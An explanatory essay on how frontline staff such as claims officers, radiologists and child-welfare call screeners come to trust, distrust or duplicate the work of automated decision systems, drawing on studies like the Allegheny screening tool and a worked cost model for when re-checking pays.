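# Frontline staff and automated decisions: distrust, duplicated work and how reliance is rebuilt

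## Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

For frontline staff, an automated decision is a decision or recommendation on a single case that software produces and that they carry out, check or can change. These staff include nurses, radiologists, claims officers, call screeners and store managers. The software can be simple. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025), a review of thirty years of research, describes early prescription checkers that worked by fixed rules and thresholds. They could intercept a dangerous combination of drugs, but complicated cases often still needed a person to settle them. Newer systems, such as a phone-based tool that rates a mole as benign or suspicious, use artificial intelligence (AI). With either kind, the result is usually right but sometimes wrong, and staff have to decide whether to act on it, check it or do the work again.

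People relied on automation too much or too little long before AI. In their review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) describe how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers, undermining their potential benefit.

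### Who acts, and who can stop it

How staff rely on a system depends on how the organisation divides the work. In some places the system only advises, as when a doctor examines a mole, reads the tool's rating and decides whether to refer the patient. In others the system decides and staff confirm, as when software calculates a benefit payment and a claims officer must approve it before it goes out. The system may also act by itself, with staff able to reverse what it does. For example, stock software places a store's order overnight, and the manager can cancel it before the lorry leaves.

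Reliance looks different in each arrangement. The doctor relies on the tool by letting its rating decide the referral, and the claims officer by approving the payment without recalculating it. The store manager relies on the system by doing nothing, so a manager who never opened the order relies on it as much as one who read it and agreed. Time pressure therefore reduces reliance when a busy doctor skips the tool, as they can, but increases it when a busy manager lets the order through. If an organisation moves from advice to automatic action, reliance may rise even though nobody's opinion of the system has changed.

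### Attitude and behaviour

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance, by contrast, is the behaviour of acting on the system's decision without redoing the work behind it.

The distinction comes from a framework by the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behaviour as far as circumstances permit. A nurse who has watched a dose calculator give correct answers for months comes to believe it is accurate, and so trusts it and is inclined to use its answers unchecked. But if the hospital requires a second calculation by hand, the nurse does one anyway. A clerk with forty files to close by five o'clock may think poorly of the software but accept its decisions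 because there is no time to do anything else. Lee and See mention similar obstacles, including operators who trust the automation and mean to use it but lack the time to engage it, and automation that takes more effort to engage than it saves.

Some researchers define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, or as the vulnerable state itself. Lee and See object that these definitions mix the effect of trust with the effects of workload and self-confidence. In practice, a manager who mistakes the nurse's second calculation for distrust will try to persuade a nurse who needs no persuading, when only the rule might need changing.

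There is also a philosophical objection to speaking of trust in software at all. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (2026), a paper on how clinicians learn to work with algorithms, explains it by contrasting a bridge, which we only rely on, with a colleague, whom we trust and who can therefore betray us. An algorithm makes no commitments, so on this view it may be reliable but never trustworthy. The paper responds with an account by Ferrario and colleagues, in which trusting a medical algorithm means relying on it while doing less to monitor what keeps it reliable. Managers hope for this reduction in monitoring when staff duplicate work. But the account defines trust as a kind of conduct, so it does not cover the trust of a nurse who is confident in the calculator and checks it anyway. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, so their account can include that nurse, and it does not require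 the machine to have promised anything.

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, complains that researchers often treat trust and dependence as interchangeable measures, as if the two were perfectly correlated. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the published correlations and found them "quite low" on average, so people who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use. On that evidence, an organisation that improves its software might see its staff's reported trust rise a good deal more than their use of the software.

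The more recent *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a stronger link. Participants who reported greater reliance on an AI adviser followed its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.425) and accounts for only about 18% of the variation in how far people agreed with the advice. The correlation may be higher partly because the questionnaire asked about intentions as well as trust, and intentions are closer to behaviour in Ajzen and Fishbein's sequence.

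*Exploring the feasibility of an artificial intelligence based clinical decision support system* reports interviews with primary care doctors about a melanoma tool, which show how hard it can be for an observer to tell trust from reliance. One doctor expected to find it hard to let a suspicious-looking lesion go even if the phone classified it as benign. The researchers took this to mean that doctors must have a high degree of trust in such a tool before they will adopt it. But the doctor could equally trust the tool in general and give more weight to their own eyes on that one lesion, or be thinking about what a missed melanoma would do to the patient.

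### Too much reliance and too little

The older terms for these problems come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads people to stop monitoring it properly or biases their decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who work around it. Parasuraman and Riley argued that abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, so a manager who blames staff for either may be overlooking decisions made by designers or managers.

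Over-reliance means accepting a system's decision when one should not, and under-reliance means rejecting or redoing it when one should accept it. Clinicians do both. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a scoping review, found that 10 of 57 studies described over-reliance or related biases, with clinicians sometimes accepting incorrect recommendations. It also reports that some clinicians dismissed alerts or scrutinised the AI's output more heavily. The review classifies the extra scrutiny as under-reliance, which is fair only if the output did not need it.

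*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that researchers have not settled what appropriate reliance is, and gives one common definition, that people agree with the AI when it is right and disagree when it is wrong. This is a severe standard for staff, who do not know at the time whether the AI is right. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) divide errors into random and systematic. If a system makes only random errors, which follow no pattern a person could spot, the best policy is to accept all its decisions where it is more accurate than the person on average, and none where it is less accurate. They cite the example of automation that is right 99% of the time beside a person who is right half the time. That person should always accept the automation's answer, and is not at fault for accepting some wrong ones as a result. Systematic errors do follow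 a pattern, e.g. they cluster in claims with an unusual feature, so a person who knows the pattern can do better by relying on the system in some cases and not others.

Appropriate reliance is therefore best understood as relying on the system when, and only when, that gives better results than not relying on it. This definition concerns the overall results of a way of working, so a single acceptance that turns out badly is not necessarily a fault. It also includes a form of under-reliance that laboratory studies tend to miss. A claims officer who recalculates every payment, finds that the software was right and approves it has rejected nothing, but has still duplicated the software's work.

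### How trust can match a system

If trust guides reliance, even loosely, it matters how well trust matches what the system can do. Lee and See describe this match in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's capability. People overtrust a system when their trust exceeds its capability, and distrust it when their trust falls short. For example, a radiologist distrusts a fracture detector if she believes it misses one break in ten when it misses one in a hundred.

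Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A store manager's trust has poor resolution if she is almost equally confident in two sales forecasts when one is badly wrong one week in fifty and the other is badly wrong one week in three.

Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to particular parts of a system or particular times. A pharmacist who accepts a program's dose calculations but checks its interaction warnings shows functional specificity. A call screener who checks more in the week after an update, and less once the results have settled, shows temporal specificity. Without specificity, a person's trust can match the system's overall reliability but still be misplaced in most of the cases they handle.

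### Alarms and silences

Many frontline systems raise an alarm on a few cases and stay silent on the rest, and staff can respond quite differently to the two. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, distinguished acting on an alarm from leaving a case alone because no alarm has sounded. The distinction came from an experiment in which students looked for a visual signal with the help of a warning indicator, whose accuracy differed between conditions. The students partly adjusted to how good the warnings were, but kept responding to worthless ones to the end. Patton, following Meyer, uses "compliance" for acting on an alarm, "reliance" for leaving a case alone when there is none, and "dependence" for both. Most other authors use "reliance" for both.

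Patton explains that false alarms mainly make staff slower to answer alarms, if they answer at all. Missed cases mainly make staff less willing to assume that all is well when no alarm sounds. The effects overlap somewhat, because someone who has sat through many false alarms may also begin to doubt the system when it is silent.

A system's flags and all-clears deserve different amounts of trust. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) give the example of a breast screening test that detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, in a population where 1% have the disease. Among 10,000 women, the test flags 80 of the 100 who have cancer and 990 of the 9,900 who are healthy, so only about 7% of the flagged women have cancer. Of the 8,930 women the test clears, 20 have cancer, or roughly one in 450.

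Someone working with such a test has good reason to doubt any single alarm and to leave unflagged cases alone. But doubting an alarm doesn't justify ignoring it if missing a case is much worse than checking again. Parasuraman and Riley attributed much disuse of automation to false alarms. The people who set the alarm threshold often fail to consider how rare the condition is, so nearly all the alarms staff receive are false.

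### When the person decides first

Schemmer and colleagues have people make a decision before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards, to show whether the advice changed their minds. Suppose a claims officer judges a claimant eligible and the software classifies the claimant as ineligible. Because the question is yes-or-no, exactly one of them is right, and the officer either keeps the original decision or switches.

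| Officer's first decision | System's decision | What the officer does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Adopts the system's decision | Rightly switching |
| Right | Wrong | Adopts the system's decision | Wrongly switching (over-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first decision | Rightly holding |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first decision | Wrongly holding (under-reliance) |

Schemmer and colleagues' scheme leaves out every case in which the officer and the software agreed from the start. Von Felten and colleagues argue that reliance cannot be inferred from these cases, because the officer may simply have followed their own judgement. An older count includes them. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the older count and ten used the newer scheme. Under the older count, an officer who reaches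 a wrong answer alone, sees the software give the same answer and keeps it has over-relied, even though the software changed nothing. Schemmer and colleagues see an important ethical difference between a system that leads a competent person into an error and one that fails to correct someone who would have erred anyway. Their four outcomes are also used to calculate ratios that measure how well a person tells good advice from bad.

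The scheme is hard to apply at the front line because few offices record what an officer thought before the software's answer appeared, and where the system decides first, the officer may not have formed a view. It also leaves out the officer who redoes a whole claim and ends up agreeing with the software. The experiments also differ from the workplace, since 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, mostly lay people or online crowd workers, rather than people who do the job.

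### An invented claims office

In a hypothetical office, software decides 1,000 claims a week and gets 2% of them, or 20, wrong. The errors are not spread evenly.

| Kind of claim | Claims a week | Error rate | Errors a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 900 | 1% | 9 |
| Irregular income | 100 | 11% | 11 |
| All claims | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |

Staff can re-check any claim. A re-check takes six minutes, costs the office £3 in wages, and catches four in five errors. An uncaught error costs £200.

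An officer who expects one mistake in every fifty claims is calibrated to the system as a whole, but expects twice as many errors as actually occur among regular claims and fewer than a fifth of the errors that occur among claims with irregular income. The officer lacks functional specificity, which neither general reassurance nor general warnings would supply.

The figures also show how colleagues can disagree about the software even when each accurately reports the error rate on their own claims. The software will make about one mistake a fortnight for an officer who handles fifty regular claims a week, but five or six a week for an officer whose fifty claims involve irregular income.

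## Why staff distrust a system, and when they are right to

A manager whose staff keep rejecting a system's decisions may conclude that the staff are biased against it. The argument is that the system makes fewer errors than they do, and that they have seen evidence of this but still prefer their own judgement. Following the less accurate judge leads to more errors, so by this reasoning their preference must be a mistake.

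In an experiment, researchers can make sure that the system is more accurate and that people know it. At work, neither may be true. Even staff who know the system is more accurate on average may distrust it in just the cases where it does worst.

### Students who kept their own answers

The strongest support for the argument comes from experiments with American college students. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army, describes several. In one design, students looked at about 200 photographs of Fort Sill, an army base, for three-quarters of a second each. About half the photographs contained a camouflaged soldier, and the students had to say whether one was there. After each answer, they saw the answer of a "contrast detector", which they believed to be a computer routine that scanned the picture for signs of a person.

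At the end, some students learned how many errors they and the detector had made. The students then chose whether their own answers or the detector's would count on ten random trials, with 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer. Of those who had learned that the detector was far better, 81% chose their own answers. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67% of students ignored an aid after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

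The students had few good reasons for this. They and the detector answered the same question about the same photograph, and no student knew anything about Fort Sill that might have helped. When the experimenters asked for written reasons, nearly a quarter of the students in one experiment said they trusted the detector less than themselves.

On the other hand, the choice cost them very little. Suppose a student was wrong on 20 photographs in every 100 and the detector on 10. Over ten trials, the student could expect to earn $4.00 in coupons from their own answers and $4.50 from the detector's. Some people might happily pay fifty cents to be judged on their own work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites research in which people knowingly gave up some accuracy for some control over an algorithm's output. Someone who does that has not misjudged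 the algorithm, although a patient or claimant harmed by the loss of accuracy could reasonably object. Staff may also have to consider whether they will be blamed for a mistake, which the students did not face over the coupons.

The preference also probably has little to do with machines. Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, in *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, gave people an X-ray screening task with advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. The participants underused both advisers. If people favour their own judgement over anyone else's, a hospital that replaced its software with a human second reader might meet similar resistance.

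### Whether the system answers first

The results were different when the aid answered before the student did. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* describes an experiment in which 91 students viewed 226 slides of the same terrain, with or without an aid that was right about 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Students with an aid erred 27% of the time when it was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right. The researchers concluded that over-reliance was more common than under-reliance, regardless of the aid's accuracy.

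Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the over-reliance to automation bias, a term Mosier and Skitka coined for using a machine's output as a shortcut instead of searching carefully. A student who sees the machine's answer first may look less hard at the photograph than one who has to answer before seeing it.

But Dzindolet and colleagues call this evidence indirect, because it comes from comparing separate studies that differed in more than when students saw the aid's answer. Students who saw it before giving their own could accept or reject it on each slide. Those who saw it afterwards had already recorded their answers, so they could rely on the aid only through a single choice about the ten trials. Either the order or the kind of choice could explain why the first group relied on the aid too much and the second too little.

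Students can be more likely to accept a wrong answer from an aid than to reject a correct one, yet still lose more answers to under-reliance, because a good aid gives them far more chances to reject a correct answer. If an aid were right on 90 of 100 slides, error rates of 0.27 and 0.13 would mean that students wrongly agreed with it on about 3 of the other 10 slides and wrongly disagreed on about 12 of the 90. These numbers are only an illustration, since the published rates combine aids of different accuracy.

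### After the system makes an error

Trust can also fall as people gain experience of a system. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied predictions of MBA students' performance based on admissions data. People became less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and some preferred human judgement even when the evidence clearly favoured the algorithm. Researchers call this algorithm aversion.

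Staff who thought a system infallible can reasonably trust it less after an error. But they should compare it with the alternative, a person who also makes errors, rather than with perfection. Many workplaces make this comparison difficult. A claims officer sees the software's errors whenever she corrects them, but may never hear about her own, because a claimant she wrongly refuses may not appeal. She could therefore honestly report that the software makes mistakes every week and that she hardly ever does.

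Errors do not always reduce reliance. Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated orange juice plant for two hours a day over three days. They could set each of three subsystems to manual or automatic control, and one subsystem occasionally failed. Participants rarely changed their settings during a session, even after a failure.

The effect may depend on what kind of error people see. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, cite earlier findings that dependence on automation varies with how obvious its errors are. For example, a nurse who sees a dose calculator suggest an adult dose for a newborn may reason that if it gets such an easy case wrong, it cannot be safe on hard ones. That would be a sound inference about a trainee, since people who fail at easy cases usually fail at hard ones too.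 But the calculator might have failed only because the date of birth was missing, in which case the error is little evidence of how it performs when records are complete. Or the same fault might affect every child on the ward. She cannot tell which without knowing the cause, and this may be partly why explaining errors can restore trust.

Distrust can also spread from one system to another. In *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* (Ross, 2008), people searched a simulated office building with two aids at once. They adjusted to how reliable each aid was, but the reliability of one also affected how much they trusted and relied on the other. The size and direction of this effect depended on whether they believed the aids were two people, two similar robots or two different robots.

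For example, a pharmacist who uses a poor drug interaction checker could come to distrust a good dose calculator on the same screen. She would be wrong to distrust the calculator if the two programs are otherwise unconnected, but right to doubt both if they take a patient's weight and allergies from the same unreliable database.

Ross also found that after an obvious error, people were less likely to agree with a human teammate than with a robot that had made the same error. This is the opposite of what one would expect from algorithm aversion, so it is probably not a general rule that people forgive machines less readily than they forgive each other.

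### Doubting alarms

It is reasonable for staff to doubt alarms more when more of them are false. Wickens and Colcombe asked student pilots to perform a task similar to flying while watching a display for aircraft on a collision course, helped by an imperfect alert. In one experiment the alert missed conflicts as often as it raised false alarms. In the other, the researchers lowered its threshold so that it gave four false alarms for every miss. The alert was right in 75% of cases in both experiments, but the counts for the simple on-off alert show that the likelihood of an alarm or a silence being correct changed.

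| Alert setting | Alarms that were correct | Silences that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Equal misses and false alarms | 36 of 46 (78%) | 24 of 34 (71%) |
| Four false alarms per miss | 42 of 58 (72%) | 18 of 22 (82%) |

The lower threshold made an alarm weaker evidence of a conflict and silence a better reason to concentrate on flying, so the pilots complied less with the alarms. They also did better at the flying task and judged conflicts more accurately. An observer who recorded only their slower response to alarms would have blamed falling trust and perhaps tried to correct it.

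### What staff know that the system does not

At work, staff often have information that the system lacks, whereas in the soldier-detection task the person and the aid had the same photograph. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied a tool that predicts from past records how likely a child is to enter foster care. The tool does not receive the text of the new report. It may therefore give a low score to a child with no history of welfare contact even when a caller has clearly alleged sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. It may also give a high score to a child with a long history when the new complaint doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

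Staff may also have an aim that the system leaves out. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a follow-up to the 2020 paper with the same main title, cites research on store managers who changed automatic stock orders. The managers considered the cost of handling products in the shop, which the ordering software ignored. Some of their changes would look like errors if judged only by the software's objective.

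Staff may also know that something has recently gone wrong. If a clinic's computers have been showing yesterday's blood results since the morning, a nurse should distrust any recommendation based on those results until someone fixes the fault, however good the software's record.

This does not show that staff usually improve on a system when they override it. Fogliato and colleagues also cite studies of pricing and stock control in which human overrides made overall performance worse. A manager can know something true about her shop and give it too much weight. We need evidence from real decisions to tell whether the extra knowledge helps, and the best comes from child welfare.

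### Call screeners with faulty scores

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, where call screeners decide which families to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses welfare, criminal justice and health records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. The highest-risk cases also carry a "mandatory" flag, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

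The county later discovered that a technical fault had been giving the tool wrong information. Live database queries returned zeros where there should have been records, so some scores were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score the screeners saw and with what they did. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate, since screeners had no choice about those.

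The screeners had taken the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, but they chose different families afterwards. Among cases whose correct score would have been high enough to flag, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Screeners did not follow every flag, and they were less likely to investigate when the flag was a mistake. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. The 66% includes the mistaken flags, so the gap between correct and mistaken flags must be somewhat wider than nine points. Screeners still followed most of the mistaken flags, though some of those decisions may have been sensible, because a family whose score should have been just below the cut-off was still at high risk.

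Screeners did much better when the score was too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. General distrust of the tool could not explain this difference, because the screeners saw similar scores for both groups. When investigators visited, they opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

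De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners managed this because they had heard the call and could open the original records, which still contained the family history that the fault had removed from the score. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. Staff who join later and learn to start with the score might do less well, but the study could not test this. The study also counts a score as wrong if it differs from the one that correct inputs would have produced, so it can't show how well screeners spot cases where the inputs are right but the score still misstates the child's risk.

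In their regression analysis, Fogliato and colleagues again found that screeners overrode most mistaken recommendations. But they found a slight automation bias when leaving a family alone required a supervisor's approval. The extra step may have led some screeners to accept a score they would otherwise have questioned.

### Reasons that screeners gave

In later fieldwork on the same tool for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. After about five years of use, the tool was still a source of tension for many of these staff. How much they relied on it depended on what they knew about a family beyond the data, what they believed the tool could do, and pressure from the organisation. Allegheny County DHS (2024), the department that runs the hotline,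 maintains that screeners always keep discretion over how to use the score, but formal discretion does not remove that pressure.

The screeners also knew that the tool predicted what might happen to a child over the long term, whereas they were concerned with whether the child was safe now. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022), which draws on this fieldwork, reports that they were unsure how to combine the two and had little or no opportunity to learn about the tool. A screener who sets aside a high score because the child is safe now may still accept the long-term prediction.

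The lack of training matters because some of the screeners' reasons could be wrong. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary of work on the tool by the research group GroupLens, quotes a worker who considered a prison sentence from ten years ago irrelevant to a family's present situation. The worker may well be right about a particular family whose circumstances they have just heard. But the county could check against past cases whether old convictions help predict harm in general. Screeners who never receive the results of such a check have no way to find out that a sensible-sounding rule is mistaken.

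### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies compare screeners' decisions with scores and provide less evidence about what happened to the children. Grimon and Mills (latest version February 2026) ran a randomised trial of a similar tool, covering 4,681 children in a Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers discussed each report, and the trial randomly selected the families whose scores they could see. The teams did not have to use the tool, but they consulted it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

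Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, though the evidence for that figure is only suggestive (p = 0.068, when the usual threshold is 0.05). A broader index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046).

The teams achieved this even though they investigated high-scoring children no more often with the score than without it. A manager who measured reliance by how often staff followed high scores would have concluded that they were ignoring the score. But the teams' discussion notes suggest that it helped them consider the new allegation in light of the family's history. Many high-scoring children already had open cases or recent investigations, so another visit might have added little.

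Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. They relied on modelling because legal and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the tool decided by itself. The Colorado and Allegheny tools were both statistical models trained on records from 2010 to 2014, and neither explained its scores. Workers may find it harder to spot errors in a newer system that gives fluent reasons for each recommendation.

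### A test for warranted distrust

Staff are right to distrust a system when the cases they doubt are the ones it more often gets wrong. To test this, an organisation can sample both the cases a person doubted and those they accepted, establish the right answer in each, and compare the system's error rates in the two samples. In the invented claims office, 11 of the software's 20 weekly errors fall among the 100 claims with irregular income. Suppose three officers each review all 1,000 claims and doubt 100 of them.

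| Claims the officer doubts | System's error rate on doubted claims | System's error rate on accepted claims |
|---|---|---|
| 100 chosen at random | 2% | 2% |
| The 100 with irregular income | 11% | 1% |
| 100 regular-income claims from one neighbourhood | 1% | 2.1% |

All three officers doubt the software equally often, so counting the claims they doubt would not distinguish them. Only the officer who doubts it on claims with irregular incomes has found its weakness. The officer who singles out a neighbourhood is also selective, but about the wrong thing. Something similar may happen in courts, since Fogliato and colleagues cite a study by Albright (2019) in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. That pattern would be warranted only if the scores understated the risk more often for Black defendants.

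This test does not apply to the students in the coupon experiment, because they had to accept the detector's answers on all ten trials or on none. The Allegheny screeners could accept some scores and reject others, and they passed more clearly when scores were too low than when scores were too high.

It can be hard to tell whether a forecast was right. The Allegheny tool predicts, among other things, whether a child will be placed outside the home, which depends partly on what the agency decides. If staff investigate a family because of a high score and the child is then removed, the removal appears to confirm the score. Grimon and Mills avoided much of this problem by using hospital records, which neither the tool nor the screening teams produced.

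Even an officer who passes the test should not necessarily override the system. Suppose she doubts the software's answers on the 100 claims with irregular income. The software makes 11 errors on these claims, but she would make 15. She is right to doubt it, but replacing its answers with her own would add four errors. She would do better to ask the claimants for payslips.

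## Duplicated work: what it is, what it costs and when it pays

Once an officer knows that the software makes mistakes, she may recalculate every claim she receives, including those with regular income, which it nearly always gets right. Her office then pays for both the software and the work it was bought to replace. If her doubts are about claims with irregular income, she could instead ask only those claimants for payslips.

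Duplicated work occurs when staff redo in full a task that the system has already done. Managers can easily miss it because a payment that an officer recalculated before approving looks the same in the records as one she approved immediately.

### Duplicated work and other kinds of checking

Staff may look again at a system's decisions without duplicating its work. In the claims office, the main practices would differ as follows.

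| Practice | What the officer does | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated work | Recalculates each claim from the beginning after the software has decided it | To feel sure of each decision |
| Targeted check | Checks the income figure on claims with irregular income | To catch errors where they are likely or costly |
| Audit sample | Re-checks a few claims chosen at random and records the results | To estimate the software's error rate |
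| Override | Replaces the software's decision with her own | To correct a decision she believes is wrong |
| Planned double reading | Decides a claim without seeing the software's answer, and a colleague settles any disagreement | To catch errors that one decision-maker would miss |

Planned double reading also repeats the whole task, but the organisation has decided that a second opinion is worth paying for. It keeps the two opinions separate until both are complete, and it can count how often they differ. An officer who recalculates a claim with the software's figure on her screen gives a less independent opinion, and nobody learns how often she agrees with the software.

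The number of overrides is a poor guide to how much work staff are repeating. A store manager who cancels an order for ice cream because the freezer has broken is overriding the software without repeating its work. An officer can spend a whole day duplicating the software's work and never override it.

With some tools, staff can check the result without redoing the task. Drogt, Milota and colleagues (2024) interviewed radiologists and pathologists at a Dutch university hospital for *The Promise of AI for Image-Driven Medicine*. One of the hospital's AI tools outlines the prostate on a scan and calculates its volume. A radiologist can quickly see whether the outline is right and, if it is, doesn't need to measure the prostate again.

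The hospital also had a highly accurate tool for detecting pulmonary embolisms, which are blood clots in the lungs. But when a doctor orders a scan to look for these clots, a radiologist always checks for them anyway. The radiologists still had to verify the tool's results, and some found its notifications disruptive. Drogt and colleagues note that the tool could speed up diagnosis only if radiologists trusted it highly. The hospital also used AI to look for clots on scans ordered for other reasons, which involves less duplication because it mostly adds a search to the usual care.

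### How one error leads to checking everything

Suppose the software miscalculates a benefit because it treats the claimant's earnings as the same every month. An officer notices and corrects the payment. She now knows that the software can be wrong, but the claims it gets wrong look the same on her screen as the ones it gets right. Re-checking every claim may be her only way to protect claimants.

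Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who regularly use automated systems for *From Tool to Agent*. One radiologist wanted his software to warn him when its search for a bleed might be less reliable, perhaps because of the thickness of the image slices or because the scan differed from its training data. He could then look harder at those scans, and his doubts about them would be less likely to spread to all the others.

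Even staff who trust a system may keep re-checking it. *Barriers, Facilitators, and Intention to Use AI for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (Kritz, Holawatsch and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 survey of 46 Austrian physicians, 24 of whom were using AI. One user wrote, "I trust AI, but I double-check its suggestions." Another complained that false alarms sometimes created extra work. But a third said that AI saved time on diagnosis and left more for complex cases, so double-checking had not cancelled the benefit for everyone.

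When the officer finds that the software was right, she approves the payment and no one records the result. If she could see what her checks had found, she might stop duplicating the work. Lee and colleagues describe a related problem among bank staff, who thought lending software had overlooked the circumstances behind some bankruptcies, such as a natural disaster. They had few ways to record these exceptions or attach an explanation in the software.

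The loss matters because no officer is likely to find the pattern alone. Suppose twenty officers share the invented office's 1,000 weekly claims equally, so each gets 45 regular claims and 5 with irregular income. They re-check every claim and catch four in five errors. After four weeks, a typical officer has found about three errors, one or two in each kind of claim, so she would reasonably conclude that the software can go wrong on any claim.

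Together, however, the officers have found about 35 errors among 400 claims with irregular income and 29 among 3,600 regular claims, or roughly one in 11 compared with one in 125. The office could have seen this difference if each officer had noted just the kind of claim and whether her answer matched the software's. Without those notes, it has spent £12,000 on checks and has no better idea of where to check next month.

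The interviews and surveys support different parts of this account, but none of them followed a group of staff from the first error they noticed to a habit of checking everything. It is therefore uncertain how often duplication begins this way.

### When a check is worth making

A check is worth making if the loss it is likely to prevent is greater than its cost. This depends on four quantities:

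- p is the probability that the system's decision is wrong.
- d is the probability that the check will catch and correct the error.
- L is the loss if the error stands.
- c is the cost of the check.

A check prevents a loss only if there is an error and the check catches it, which happens with probability p × d. The average loss prevented is therefore p × d × L, and staff should check when

p × d × L > c.

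Dividing both sides by d × L gives the error rate above which checking pays:

p > c ÷ (d × L).

In the invented office, a re-check costs £3 and catches four in five errors, and an uncaught error costs £200. Re-checking therefore saves money when the error rate is above 3 ÷ (0.8 × 200), or 1.875%. The software's error rate is 11% on claims with irregular income, so re-checking them pays. On regular claims the rate is 1%, and re-checking costs more than it saves.

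| What officers re-check | Weekly cost | Errors caught | Loss prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 claims | £3,000 | 16 | £3,200 | £200 gain |
| Only the 100 with irregular income | £300 | 8.8 | £1,760 | £1,460 gain |
| Only the 900 regular claims | £2,700 | 7.2 | £1,440 | £1,260 loss |

A manager who knew only the overall error rate of 2% would see that it exceeded the threshold and might approve of checking everything. The office would come out £200 ahead, but only because the gain on claims with irregular income would outweigh a large loss on the regular ones. Checking only the irregular claims would take ten hours a week instead of a hundred and leave the office £1,260 better off.

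If an uncaught error caused a loss of more than £375, it would be worth checking the regular claims too. The loss should include the harm to the claimant as well as the cost to the office, since someone who cannot pay the rent because of a mistake may lose far more than the office does. In a hospital, one missed diagnosis may be so harmful that staff should check thousands of correct results to prevent it. The law also requires some checks, whatever the result of this calculation.

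We can use the rule to judge staff who check less. Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, describe automation complacency as a reduced tendency to verify AI outputs, which leads people to miss errors. If all the officers in the invented office stop re-checking regular claims, together they will let through about nine errors a week, and a manager who saw only those errors might call them complacent. But re-checking would cost £2,700 a week and prevent £1,440 of losses. To show that the officers were complacent, the manager would need to show that they had checked less than was worthwhile.

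The simple rule assumes that a check never makes a decision worse. Suppose officers wrongly change one in every 200 correct decisions they re-check, and each new error also costs £200. Checking all the claims would introduce about five errors a week, costing £980 and turning the £200 gain into a £780 loss. Checking only the irregular claims would introduce about one error a fortnight and still leave a gain of £1,371. Duplicated work is especially prone to this problem because most of the decisions being re-checked were already right.

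It also assumes that staff have time for every check that would save more than it costs. If they don't, they should begin with the checks that prevent the greatest loss for each pound or minute spent. In the invented office, a £3 check prevents an average loss of £17.60 on a claim with irregular income, but only £1.60 on one with regular income. An officer who checks claims in order of arrival could run out of time before reaching those with irregular income.

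Some checks are worth making even though they lose money, because they provide information. If the office re-checked 20 regular claims a week at random, it would spend £60 and prevent £32 of losses on average. The remaining £28 would pay for a chance to notice if the software got worse at these claims. A sample this small would reveal a modest change only slowly, so the office would need more evidence to decide when to drop a check entirely.

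### What checking costs at work

Real organisations rarely know these quantities as precisely as the invented office does. Even the effort a check takes is uncertain, because much of it is attention that nobody records. The evidence on this effort comes mainly from healthcare, and much of it is self-reported by staff.

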